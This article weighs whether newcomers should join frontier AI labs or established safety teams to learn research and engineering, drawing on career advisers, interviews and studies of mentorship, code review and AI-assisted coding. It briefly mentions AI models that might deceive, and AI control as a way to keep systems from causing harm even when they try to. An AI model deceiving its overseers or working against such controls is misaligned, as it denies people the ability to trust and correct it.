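# Joining a frontier AI lab or established safety team to learn research and engineering

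## Who advises joining a lab, and what they say

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. One well-known way into the field is a job at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another is a job on an established safety team, one with experienced staff and a record of safety research. Some of these teams are inside frontier labs, while others, such as the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, are outside them.

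The argument for both routes starts from a shortage of mentors. A newcomer can learn programming and basic machine learning from courses, and can practise by reproducing the results of published papers. Generating good ideas and designing experiments to test them are harder to learn alone. Adam Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, wrote that learning these skills takes a long time and involves working with experienced researchers, either in a PhD programme or in an industrial lab. He also warned that internships at groups devoted to beneficial AI often came with limited mentorship, because the field was new and growing fast. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, likewise wrote that "alignment is mentorship-constrained."

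Advisers give two reasons for joining a lab: experienced colleagues will make the newcomer better at research, and the work itself may make real AI systems safer. A job can offer one without the other. An engineer who helps to train a larger model under an excellent manager may learn a great deal while making the world less safe, and an engineer who runs useful safety tests may have nobody nearby with time to teach. Gleave, Ngo, Rohin Shah, Charlie Rogers-Smith and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours do not recommend a lab to everyone.

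### Learning to engineer

Gleave gives the plainest endorsement of labs as a place to learn, though his advice covers only research engineering. He divides technical AI research into software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, directing research, and theory. Research engineers mostly turn ideas into working models, with some software engineering. They build and debug the code, training runs and experiments that research depends on. He wrote that the best way to learn this is to "work somewhere there is both high-quality engineering and cutting-edge research".

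In practice that meant applying for residencies, which are fixed-term training posts at industrial labs. Gleave's top four labs were DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain (merged with DeepMind in 2023) and Facebook AI Research, and he added Anthropic and Redwood Research as smaller groups with a safety focus. The document is dated July 2020, before Anthropic existed, so he must have revised the list later. He thought a PhD "far from ideal" for learning engineering, because the supervisor cares mainly about research direction and the other students are "at best adequate engineers". An older 80,000 Hours guide, *AI safety researcher career review*, told aspiring engineers that they could skip the PhD and either take a master's degree or "train up in industry".

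Gleave was a PhD candidate at Berkeley when he wrote this, and he had interviewed research engineers and helped with PhD admissions. He offered the advice as personal opinion and had no data on how people from each route did afterwards.

His advice is also almost entirely about training rather than impact. He told readers not to worry much about whether a team's agenda seemed useful, because people with some experience move easily between teams and labs. He made an exception for engineers who build shared infrastructure. Their work speeds up research across a whole company, and he thought it might do net harm at a company working towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) without a strong commitment to safety.

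He gave different advice to people who wanted to do research more than engineering, encouraging most of them to do a PhD. He made the same case again in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He still thought that everyone should apply for a residency, because they would learn a lot and could start the PhD a year later.

### Leads and contributors

Many later advisers have borrowed the distinction behind this split from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a set of answers for would-be alignment researchers. Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith copied almost all of Shah's account of the field's jobs.

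Shah distinguished research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying out projects quickly and well. The roles overlap, since a lead who cannot run an experiment will choose badly and a contributor makes small research decisions all day. For work on existing models, Shah wanted a lead to have strong research taste (good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing), strong knowledge of machine learning and alignment, and at least moderate programming skill. A contributor needed strong programming skill but only moderate research taste. DeepMind called the two roles research scientist and research engineer, and required a PhD only of the scientists. Anthropic used one title, "member of technical staff", for both.

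Even where employers did not ask for a PhD, most project leads had one. Shah explained this by saying that PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn in other ways. But people who are already good at research are also more likely to start a PhD, so the pattern alone doesn't show that he is right. Still, in April 2022 he could name ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding, although he thought it plausible that several of them would do much better work in five years if they took a PhD instead. When a commenter in the discussion *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* suggested that any gain in research taste depends entirely on the supervisor, Shah doubted it and pointed to other possible mechanisms.

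The distinction matters to a newcomer because a lab job trains the two roles unequally. Rogers-Smith agreed with Gleave about engineering and called academia a generally poor place to learn it. He thought leads most need mentorship from a great researcher and a good environment to practise in, which people find most often in a PhD and sometimes in industry. A research engineer can move gradually towards leading projects, but has less time for research than a PhD student. However, he noticed that the boundary between the roles was dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because their research relied so much on engineering at scale. He advised that someone who can get a research or engineering job with better mentorship than they would expect in a PhD should probably not do the PhD.

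Rogers-Smith suggested that people spend their first couple of years wherever they will grow the most, then go wherever they can do the best alignment research. He called Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research and OpenAI "a safe bet". In the same passage he raised a worry that is in tension with that endorsement and has held up better. He feared that people would build skills for a few years and then never switch to the most valuable work, because it is easy to persuade oneself that one's current job is helping, even at a lab that claims to focus on safety.

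Ngo wrote that people with little research experience should above all look for the best mentor they can find. He gave a professor's research group and an internship at an AI lab as examples, without ranking them. Most of the best researchers were not yet working on alignment in 2023, so the best mentor might be someone outside the field. But PhDs are long and powerful AI might arrive soon, so he added that a student should pick a supervisor who would be excited to oversee some alignment-relevant work. He also allowed that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone trying this to choose research that produces results quickly.

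These advisers agree on a good deal, but they did not reach their views independently. Rogers-Smith copied material from Shah and Gleave, who both commented on the draft, as did Ngo. Gleave thanked Shah for feedback on his own document. Shah and Gleave both reviewed 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review*, which also thanks Rogers-Smith. The advisers' agreement is best read as the shared opinion of a small group of people who have hired and supervised researchers, which carries some weight, but less than the number of guides would suggest.

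### The 80,000 Hours verdict

80,000 Hours considered the broader question of whether to take any kind of job at these companies. It published its review in June 2023 as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which became *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) after a substantial rewrite in August 2024. In a post of the same title, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events in the intervening year had made them more concerned about working for these companies, and that they also wanted to explain why they still thought it made sense for some people.

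Small changes in the charity's wording suggest that between 2023 and 2024 it became less confident in the impact of these jobs, but no less confident in them as preparation. In 2023 its first point in favour was that "many roles" had a high potential for impact by reducing risks from AI. In 2024 this became "some roles". In both years it described such jobs as "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital". Career capital is the charity's term for the skills, connections, credentials and character that let a person do more good later.

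80,000 Hours rates working at a frontier lab so highly as preparation for two main reasons. Frontier labs build the newest models and employ many of the people who will shape how AI develops, so they are a good place to learn about the technology and its risks. They are also high-performing, fast-growing organisations, and the charity thinks people learn a lot on any such team. It adds that career capital can matter more than direct impact early in a career, since junior employees usually have little direct impact and have decades left to use what they learn.

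80,000 Hours' overall recommendation is nevertheless "it's complicated". It favours roles that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risks: safety research and engineering, some governance work, the design of company safety policies, and information security. It thinks the great majority of other jobs, including sales, marketing and research on more powerful models, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

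80,000 Hours disagrees with Gleave here. Gleave told learners not to worry much about whether a team's agenda was useful. 80,000 Hours is wary of people taking a somewhat harmful job to learn from it, and generally tells them to try hard to build the same career capital elsewhere, though it doesn't rule this out entirely. A newcomer with an offer from a capabilities team, which works on making models more powerful, will therefore get different advice from the two.

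The review is based on expert opinion. The charity drew on three surveys of people it regards as knowledgeable, and it warns that its understanding probably has gaps. The review gives no figures on how people who took such jobs fared afterwards. Its verdict is also getting old. In September 2026 the charity still gave August 2024 as the date of the last substantial update, and its assessments of individual companies date largely from that period.

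80,000 Hours' newer advice addresses people who already have these jobs or expect to have one soon. *What should you do next?* (2026) tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples all come from OpenAI. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which prompted clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who once led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This advice is about using a position and doesn't help a beginner decide whether a lab would teach them well. The charity's founder, Ben Todd, still treats whether to join as an open question. In a May 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he went through arguments for and against safety-minded people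 joining frontier companies, and stressed peer effects and the discipline of continually questioning one's own motives.

### Joining for the work itself

Shah makes the strongest recent case for joining, and he bases it on impact. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview Robert Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours on 4 December 2025, he called the safety teams inside AI companies "probably the biggest force" in the technical work that makes real systems safer, and gave that as his reason for joining one. He didn't mention training. He runs such a team, and Wiblin had just asked him for a pitch, which are both reasons to discount the remark somewhat. The remark also covers only safety teams, not frontier labs in general.

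Earlier in the interview, Shah said that over the previous year or two his team's needs had shifted towards "people who just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and away from people who want to find the ideal solution and write a research paper about it. This is because developers of a product like Gemini, Google's family of AI models, have to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running fast and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements. Shah's team had plenty of ideas but found it harder to get them into the product, so it needed more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He still wanted research taste and conceptual ability, because somebody has to build a sound test of whether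 a safety measure works.

Shah was asking for people closer to what his FAQ calls contributors than to what it calls leads. A newcomer on such a team would probably get a lot of practice at making safety measures work inside a large and fragile system, and less at inventing a research agenda. Someone who hopes to become a lead therefore has reason to ask what the particular job involves before accepting it.

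In the team's next recruitment notice, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) put impact "first and foremost", followed by support from the company's leadership and access to frontier models and computing power. They then listed learning from "fantastic colleagues" as a separate attraction. They expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting its research into practice.

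They also said that applicants do not need to be experienced researchers, since some roles depend more on engineering skill. The jobs are still hard to get. Passing the tests that Rogers-Smith collected in 2022 already took a good deal of self-teaching. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing people who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and an Anthropic engineer asked whether a candidate could, in a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. By 2026 Farquhar and Shah cared mostly about how productive a person would be with strong coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. They allowed the agents in every engineering interview and expected most candidates who chose not to use them to fail. Shah had said in the December interview that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic or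 OpenAI, and that the large number of AI-assisted applications made open calls less likely in future.

A beginner may therefore need to learn a lot elsewhere before a lab will hire them. Some can learn from lab staff without being hired. Farquhar and Shah encourage interested members of their team to advise outside research projects, and report that many of the people advised this way now work full-time on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

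## How working in a team teaches research and engineering

People get better at research by making decisions, finding out whether those decisions were good, and adjusting. Some decisions take much longer to judge than others. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a programmer can usually tell within minutes or hours whether a piece of code works, but it may take days or weeks to learn whether an experiment was well designed, and months to learn whether the whole project was worth doing.

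Nanda compares the learner to a neural network, which needs plenty of good data before its predictions become reliable. People who write code get many corrections a week, but may find out only a few times a year whether they chose a good project. He therefore tells newcomers not to worry about research taste at first, but to learn skills with faster feedback and rely on a mentor's taste. Those without a mentor can try unambitious projects, such as small improvements to published papers, and drop them if they go badly.

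Suppose a newcomer is building a monitor, a program that reads requests to a chatbot and flags the ones that would help with a cybercrime. If the code crashes, the newcomer finds out the same day and hardly needs a senior colleague's help. A flaw in the experiment is harder to see. The newcomer might test the monitor only on harmful requests, find that it catches nearly all of them, and start writing up the result. Nanda said that papers often don't check how often such a monitor flags ordinary traffic, although a company can't use one that does so frequently. A colleague who has tried to deploy a monitor in a product will ask for that check before the experiment starts, which might save two weeks. The same colleague may also know that the monitor would cost too much to run on every request. Otherwise, the newcomer might learn this only after months of work, when nobody adopts the monitor.

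Senior colleagues therefore help most where feedback is slowest. Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of MATS fellows he supervises, and often doesn't read their code. In that time he can quickly share a sense of priorities that would take them a long time to develop on their own.

However, a mentor's early opinion is a prediction, and it may be wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the final set of 92 pairs included only judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, the estimated agreement between humans was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. A newcomer who adopts one mentor's taste will also pick up some of that mentor's mistakes.

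### One code change, from draft to correction

Code review is the most routine form of this teaching. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) describes the industry-standard process at a large American online retailer. An engineer first drafts changes on a branch, a separate version of the code that cannot affect the live one. Two colleagues usually then read the draft, one from the engineer's own team and one who knows that part of the codebase, and comment on particular passages. The engineer replies, asks follow-up questions and corrects the code, and can merge it into the live version only after the review.

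A reviewer of the monitor might notice that the newcomer trained and tested it on some of the same requests, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The newcomer could easily have missed this because the program runs without an error. If the reviewer also explains why the overlap matters, the newcomer can avoid it in the next experiment. Managers at the retailer ask senior staff to include their reasoning for this purpose. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside engineers to rate a sample of 5,377 review comments. The engineers judged 76% of them helpful and found that about half explained the reason for a suggestion.

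The economists wanted to know whether engineers teach each other more when they sit together. Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's teams shared a building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because a new member couldn't get a desk near the team. When the offices closed in 2020, everybody worked from home and this difference stopped mattering, so the economists could compare how feedback changed on the two kinds of team.

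While the offices were open, engineers who shared a building with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each code change. Most of that advantage disappeared after the offices closed. In the economists' preferred estimate, sitting near teammates raised feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per change. Comments from people outside the team didn't follow this pattern, so the teams in one building probably didn't just have work that needed more discussion.

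New and young engineers gained the most feedback from sitting near their teammates, and they seem to have learned from it. During the closures, engineers who had shared a building with their team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that the firm had to reverse the whole change. Such bugs occurred in only about 3.5% of changes. The gap was larger for engineers who had spent more months on a team that shared a building. This evidence is weaker than the result on comments because it relies on statistical controls to make the two groups comparable, but it suggests that the benefit lasted after the extra feedback stopped.

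This took time from senior engineers. Those who sat with their teams made 0.76 fewer code changes a month than those who didn't, at a firm where an engineer typically made about two a month in the main codebase.

The study probably carries over well to research engineers who work in a lab's shared codebase, since they also have to get colleagues to accept their changes. It carries over less well to research taste, because the economists measured comments and bugs, not whether anyone chose better problems. Because they compared people within one company, they also cannot show that a newcomer would learn more at a lab than in a PhD programme. Applicants still have a reason to ask where the team sits, since having even one teammate in another building reduced feedback by 14.5% among those who still sat together, apparently because the whole team moved its meetings online.

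### Shared codebases and notebooks

Nanda thinks it is much harder to learn outside a technology company how to work in a large codebase that hundreds of people have written and still use. Nobody can keep all of it in their head, so an engineer has to know when to dig into somebody else's code to find a fault and when to trust that it works. Practising the short puzzles common in coding interviews does little to develop this skill.

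He gave an example of why it matters for safety. Researchers can sometimes find a concept inside a model and strengthen it, so one could imagine strengthening Gemini's concept of being ethical. This would take very little extra computation, but an engineer would have to change the complex, highly optimised code that runs the model for users. Other teams depend on that code, so they would have to work out whether the change could break their own work, and some would resist it. A researcher who has only worked with small open models may never meet this problem.

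Nanda said that quick, rough code in a notebook is often enough for good research in academia and independent work. A notebook is an interactive document where a researcher runs a few lines at a time and looks at the result. Speed matters more in this kind of work than careful construction. He treats machine-learning engineering as an additional skill, which includes making training run efficiently and working out why a model has learned badly when the program reports no error. He thinks a lack of experience with large codebases doesn't rule anyone out of a lab job if they are good enough at research.

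People who have worked in labs disagree about how much a lab's own software helps. Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) lists mentorship and competent collaborators among the attractions of the safety team he was about to join. One commenter on the post disputed the idea that every experiment runs more smoothly inside a lab. The commenter wrote that lab software makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more tiresome, and that the most productive approach is often to avoid it as far as possible.

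Another commenter replied that the advantage comes from people. Top researchers have little time for outsiders, but colleagues can get their help, and get it quickly because labs hire for speed. This commenter thought that feedback usually improves a project at a lab, but more often ends in deadlock elsewhere. They also defended the infrastructure, because labs give each researcher enough computing power to run both larger experiments and more small ones. The first commenter agreed about the people and the computing power, and thought lab colleagues gave better answers than people outside because labs know things they haven't published, but still didn't think the software was any better.

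The two mostly agreed about what a newcomer would want to know. Lab colleagues can give advice on an experiment sooner, even where the lab's software makes results slower to arrive. Both were generalising from their own experience and offered no measurements.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and answers many of the questions that newcomers used to ask colleagues. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Many now took questions to Claude, the company's AI model, before asking a person, and one estimated doing so for 80–90% of questions. About half said they worked with their teammates much as before, but others had less contact with them. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but said they get better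 answers and "learn faster".

Other employees worried about what they no longer learned along the way. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and gradually learns how the whole system fits together. Claude often goes straight to the bug, so the engineer misses that reading. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skill to check Claude's work but may lose it by relying on Claude. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

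These impressions come from volunteers who knew their employer could see their names, and the models at the time were much weaker than today's. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the worry in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

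According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. In Nanda's terms, the developers who used AI lost some of their fastest feedback.

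How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also covers only the first hour or so with a new tool, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so it doesn't show what happens to a beginner over two years on a team.

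Nanda said that people who are coding in order to learn should write the code themselves and use AI only as a tutor, while people who just need the job done can let AI write it. Lab employees usually need the job done, so a newcomer who wants to learn engineering may have to set aside some work to do by hand, as a few of Anthropic's engineers already did to keep in practice.

Nanda also guessed that the skills needed for large codebases would be much harder to automate than other coding skills, and would stay useful for much longer. Anthropic's findings gave this some support at the time. More than half of its respondents said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work, and they tended to keep design decisions and anything that required knowing how the organisation worked. But between February and August 2025, code design and planning grew from 1% to about 10% of the staff's use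 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The newest relevant evidence is about designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. *TasteVal* compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem by measuring how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

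The experiment weakens one reason for believing Nanda's guess, though it doesn't test the guess directly, because nobody in it had to work in a codebase shared by hundreds of people. In the same interview, Nanda described language models as good at junior-level work and "quite bad" at matching experts. A year later, a model beat experts at a part of research that he expects people to learn slowly. Newcomers therefore can't be sure that senior engineering will stay beyond language models for long.

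However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and picked ones whose results are quick and easy to check. AI does worse at deciding what to work on. In the *TASTE* comparison of safety proposals, Baig and colleagues found that the best model agreed with the experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for humans. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. This test rewards resemblance to human work,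 so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

For now, newcomers have the most to gain from senior colleagues' judgement about which projects are worth months of effort. AI may also help people acquire that judgement, because if it shortens projects, newcomers will see more of them succeed or fail each year.

### Busy managers and narrow jobs

None of this helps a newcomer whose colleagues have no time to teach them. Nanda said managing people well is a very different skill from doing good research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are so busy. He thinks the same applies to managers in industry.

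Companies also have weak incentives to teach. The retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied expected engineers to review code when asked, but didn't explicitly reward detailed comments, because engineers could too easily earn the reward with superficial ones. It also lost some of the people it had trained. During the office closures, 1.2% of the engineers from teams that had sat together left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. Nanda is more optimistic about managers' motives, because his life is easier when the people on his team are great researchers. That gives a manager a good reason to teach people who will stay, but AI researchers often change employers, as Nanda did when he worked at Anthropic before joining DeepMind.

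A newcomer with an attentive manager can still learn only part of the job. Nanda said some industry teams give people little autonomy and want them only to do engineering or work on a very specific agenda. Ngo and Shah once argued online about whether this happened to research engineers at DeepMind. Shah could name two research engineers in safety who were leading research projects, but he expected that most leads would still have PhDs if he assigned roles on ability alone.

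Ngo replied that DeepMind could let engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than other companies did. DeepMind's two job titles came with different expectations, while OpenAI didn't officially separate the roles. Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, knew of research engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects. Shah asked for details and still thought that differences in experience explained most of the pattern.

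Ngo and Shah never settled the question, and their exchange is now several years old. But Ngo's point about expectations matters to a learner even if Shah was right about ability. An engineer who rarely chooses projects will probably remain less experienced at it than the scientists.

Nanda thinks industry tends to offer more resources, larger projects and better training in engineering, while academia tends to offer more freedom, but that "the variance between teams typically dominates". He advises applicants to speak privately with people who already work for a prospective manager or supervisor, and to ask how much time that person gives them and what they would change. He warns against supervisors who have a great reputation but whose own students speak badly of them.

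## What the newcomer may give up or make worse

Even with an attentive manager, a newcomer at a frontier lab works for a company that is racing its rivals to build very powerful AI, and the work may bring dangerous systems closer. The newcomer may also gradually adopt the company's view of the risks, and may lose some freedom to choose, publish and discuss their research.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

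The simplest argument against these jobs, as 80,000 Hours puts it, is that they leave people less time to work out how to make general AI systems safe. The leading companies want to build such systems, which could be very dangerous. An engineer who trains larger models brings them closer directly, and a salesperson does so indirectly, because sales revenue pays for more research.

The charity makes an exception for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, though it accepts that some of them also speed up AI. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Most researchers regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. The charity guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says it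 is very controversial which research does.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers should expect their work to overlap with capabilities work, because safety work aims to produce a model that does what people want, and customers will pay for that. He is therefore suspicious of safety research that could never make a model more useful. He judges a project by whether it "differentially" advances safety, meaning that it helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general.

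One objection is that a company will do commercially useful safety work anyway. Nanda replied that companies often miss such opportunities, or act only when a problem has become urgent. They then tend to use the standard fix of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He doesn't think that would work for a problem like deception, so he wants better methods ready in advance.

Some people who write about AI risk advise engineers never to join a frontier lab, even for a safety job. They argue that no lab is on course to solve alignment before it builds AI more capable than people, so most safety research there mainly helps the company to keep going. They also doubt that labs teach much, saying that anyone a lab would hire as a machine-learning researcher can already do good research elsewhere and would find little mentorship inside. The high hiring bar at labs fits the claim about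 ability, but the claim about mentorship conflicts with what several people who have worked in labs report, and the critics offer no figures for it.

Their opponents reply that labs can't align their models without people who know how, and that somebody inside has to turn outside research into changes to the product. One of them supposed that labs have a 20% chance of building safe superintelligence, and thought raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. A critic answered that the same person might leave outside researchers less time. If those researchers had much better odds of success, a tiny drop in their odds could cancel the gain. Both sides made up their percentages for the sake of argument.

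They traced much of their disagreement to whether labs are seriously trying to solve alignment. People who expect the solution to look like ordinary deep learning, the method behind today's models, tend to think the labs are trying, while those who doubt the solution will look like that, or who distrust the companies' leaders, see something closer to public relations. Nanda's test is therefore useful mainly to people who already believe that safety work at a lab can succeed.

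In August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that, among capabilities jobs, work on larger models trained on more data sped up AI the most. It thought post-training, the fine-tuning and product work that comes afterwards, mattered less. Labs have since made much of their progress through reinforcement learning in post-training, so a post-training job may not be a harmless place for a newcomer to learn.

The charity also acknowledges that speed can sometimes reduce risk, for example if an unusually responsible company stays ahead of careless ones. Employees of any lab can say this about their own employer but, as Chughtai pointed out in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, it can't be true of every lab at once.

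### How much one person adds

A beginner might reasonably think that one more junior engineer makes no difference. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to jobs that advance capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. One anonymous adviser tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the total by about 0.017%. The adviser thought the safety benefit from what that person learned, and from the influence they might gain, was likely to be much larger.

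The estimate depends on who is counted, because many NeurIPS authors do work that has little to do with the most capable models. If only 1,000 researchers push the frontier forward, one more would add 0.1%, six times as much as under the NeurIPS count. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, an extra person working for a year would bring the field forward by about an hour and a half under the NeurIPS count and almost nine hours under the smaller one.

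Neither figure measures harm. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the rate of progress. An engineer who fixes a large training run may contribute far more than the average author, and a beginner far less. Even a correct figure in hours wouldn't show how much losing those hours increases the danger. The adviser believed that speeding up AI at that point reduced safety only slightly, and somebody who disagrees can accept the fraction and still turn down the job.

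The benefit is just as uncertain, since it depends on the person later moving to safety work. Rogers-Smith feared that people who plan to switch never do, in which case the world would get the speed-up without the safety benefit.

The adviser added that the argument doesn't apply to large labs or funders. It is also weak for anyone who advises a lot of people. A careers service that sends 100 engineers into capabilities work adds 1.7% to a pool of 6,000, or 10% to a pool of 1,000.

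Critics made a related complaint about the 80,000 Hours job board. They said in 2023 and 2024 that it listed engineering and support jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, and presented them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Readers could click through to apply without seeing the charity's warnings. The charity removed one listing that looked too focused on capabilities but defended the others, saying that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some readers. Another critic wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly resolved their own objections.

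### "Someone else would do it"

80,000 Hours gives little weight to another defence of taking a capabilities job, that the company would otherwise hire the next applicant. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so an extra candidate probably increases the total work they get done. The charity also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing something one believes to be harmful, even if somebody else would otherwise do it.

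Will MacAskill, who co-founded the charity, once relied more heavily on replaceability. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre suggested that this was why he hadn't treated the harm done by Wall Street jobs as a reason to avoid them.

Being replaceable also reduces the credit a safety researcher can claim. Chughtai noted that far more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next candidate may or may not be much worse. Applicants who ignore the harm of a capabilities job because somebody else would do it should discount the good they would do in a safety job for the same reason. One commenter on Chughtai's post argued that the next candidate would still care less about safety. That is a good reason to accept a job where the employee's own judgement affects the result, but few junior jobs are like that.

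A newcomer might accept that a job is somewhat harmful and still want it for the training. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* explains why the charity distrusts such plans. People who choose the career with the highest estimated benefit from several options will often choose one they have overestimated. They are especially likely to fool themselves if they stand to gain money or status, as they do at a lab. They may overlook slower harms, such as damage to their reputation or character. They may also be wrong to think that only consequences matter, a view that 220 of 931 philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards. There is also often a similar job that does less harm.

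80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many philosophers would permit serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger might be enough. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a lab job, and in its 2023 review the charity said it was "really unclear" how jobs that advance capabilities fit the framework, though it thought many junior capabilities jobs would do no harm. The charity's point about alternatives is probably the most useful for beginners, because they can check whether another employer would teach the same skills.

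### Coming to see the risks as the company does

Chughtai expected a lab job to change people's opinions in ways they might not endorse beforehand. The most ordinary cause is that people tend to move towards the typical view of those they read and talk to. The typical lab employee may be less frightened of future AI than a newcomer who came to work on safety. Newcomers may also defer too much to senior colleagues.

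Money may also make it harder to think clearly about the risks, because lab employees usually receive part of their pay as shares and become richer if the company succeeds. Chughtai worried less about this at Google DeepMind and Meta, where employees can sell their shares on the stock market, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could sell only rarely. The worry was greatest for the people who decide whether to release a model.

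A newcomer's colleagues may be right. They see unreleased models and know how the company makes decisions, so newcomers sometimes change their minds because they have learned something. But in its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours reported a warning from experts that people can change their minds at a lab without meeting an argument they would have accepted before they joined. A newcomer who writes down their views on the first day, and what would change them, can later check whether anything on that list happened.

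The evidence here consists of opinions that Chughtai and 80,000 Hours gathered. Neither followed employees' views over time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that keeping a very different perspective from the people around him is "a bit hard" and takes active effort. He advised people who are no better at this than he is to avoid labs with little interest in safety.

Comparing lab employees with outsiders wouldn't show whether working at a lab changes people's views, because people choose where to work and when to leave. According to Fortune (2024), the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16. When worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. A better study would survey people who had offers from labs, then survey them again every year, whether they accepted or declined.

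Juniors are probably more exposed to their colleagues' influence. They join to learn from senior people, and it is hard to copy someone's judgement about experiments without also picking up their views on which risks are worth studying. Juniors are less exposed to the problem Chughtai feared most, since they rarely decide whether to release a model. Both points are inferences from how the jobs work, and nobody quoted here has tested them.

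### Choosing research and publishing it

Chughtai wrote that most people who join a lab should expect to speed up an existing research agenda, unless they are senior or have unusual freedom. This suits a beginner with no agenda yet better than someone ready to become a research lead. Chughtai added that most promising safety agendas began outside frontier labs. For example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are trying to.

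Some lab researchers do get a lot of freedom. One commenter on Chughtai's post reported "a shocking amount of research freedom" and said that a paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model, would not have happened without it. But the commenter called this a sample of one and thought it quite unrepresentative of labs.

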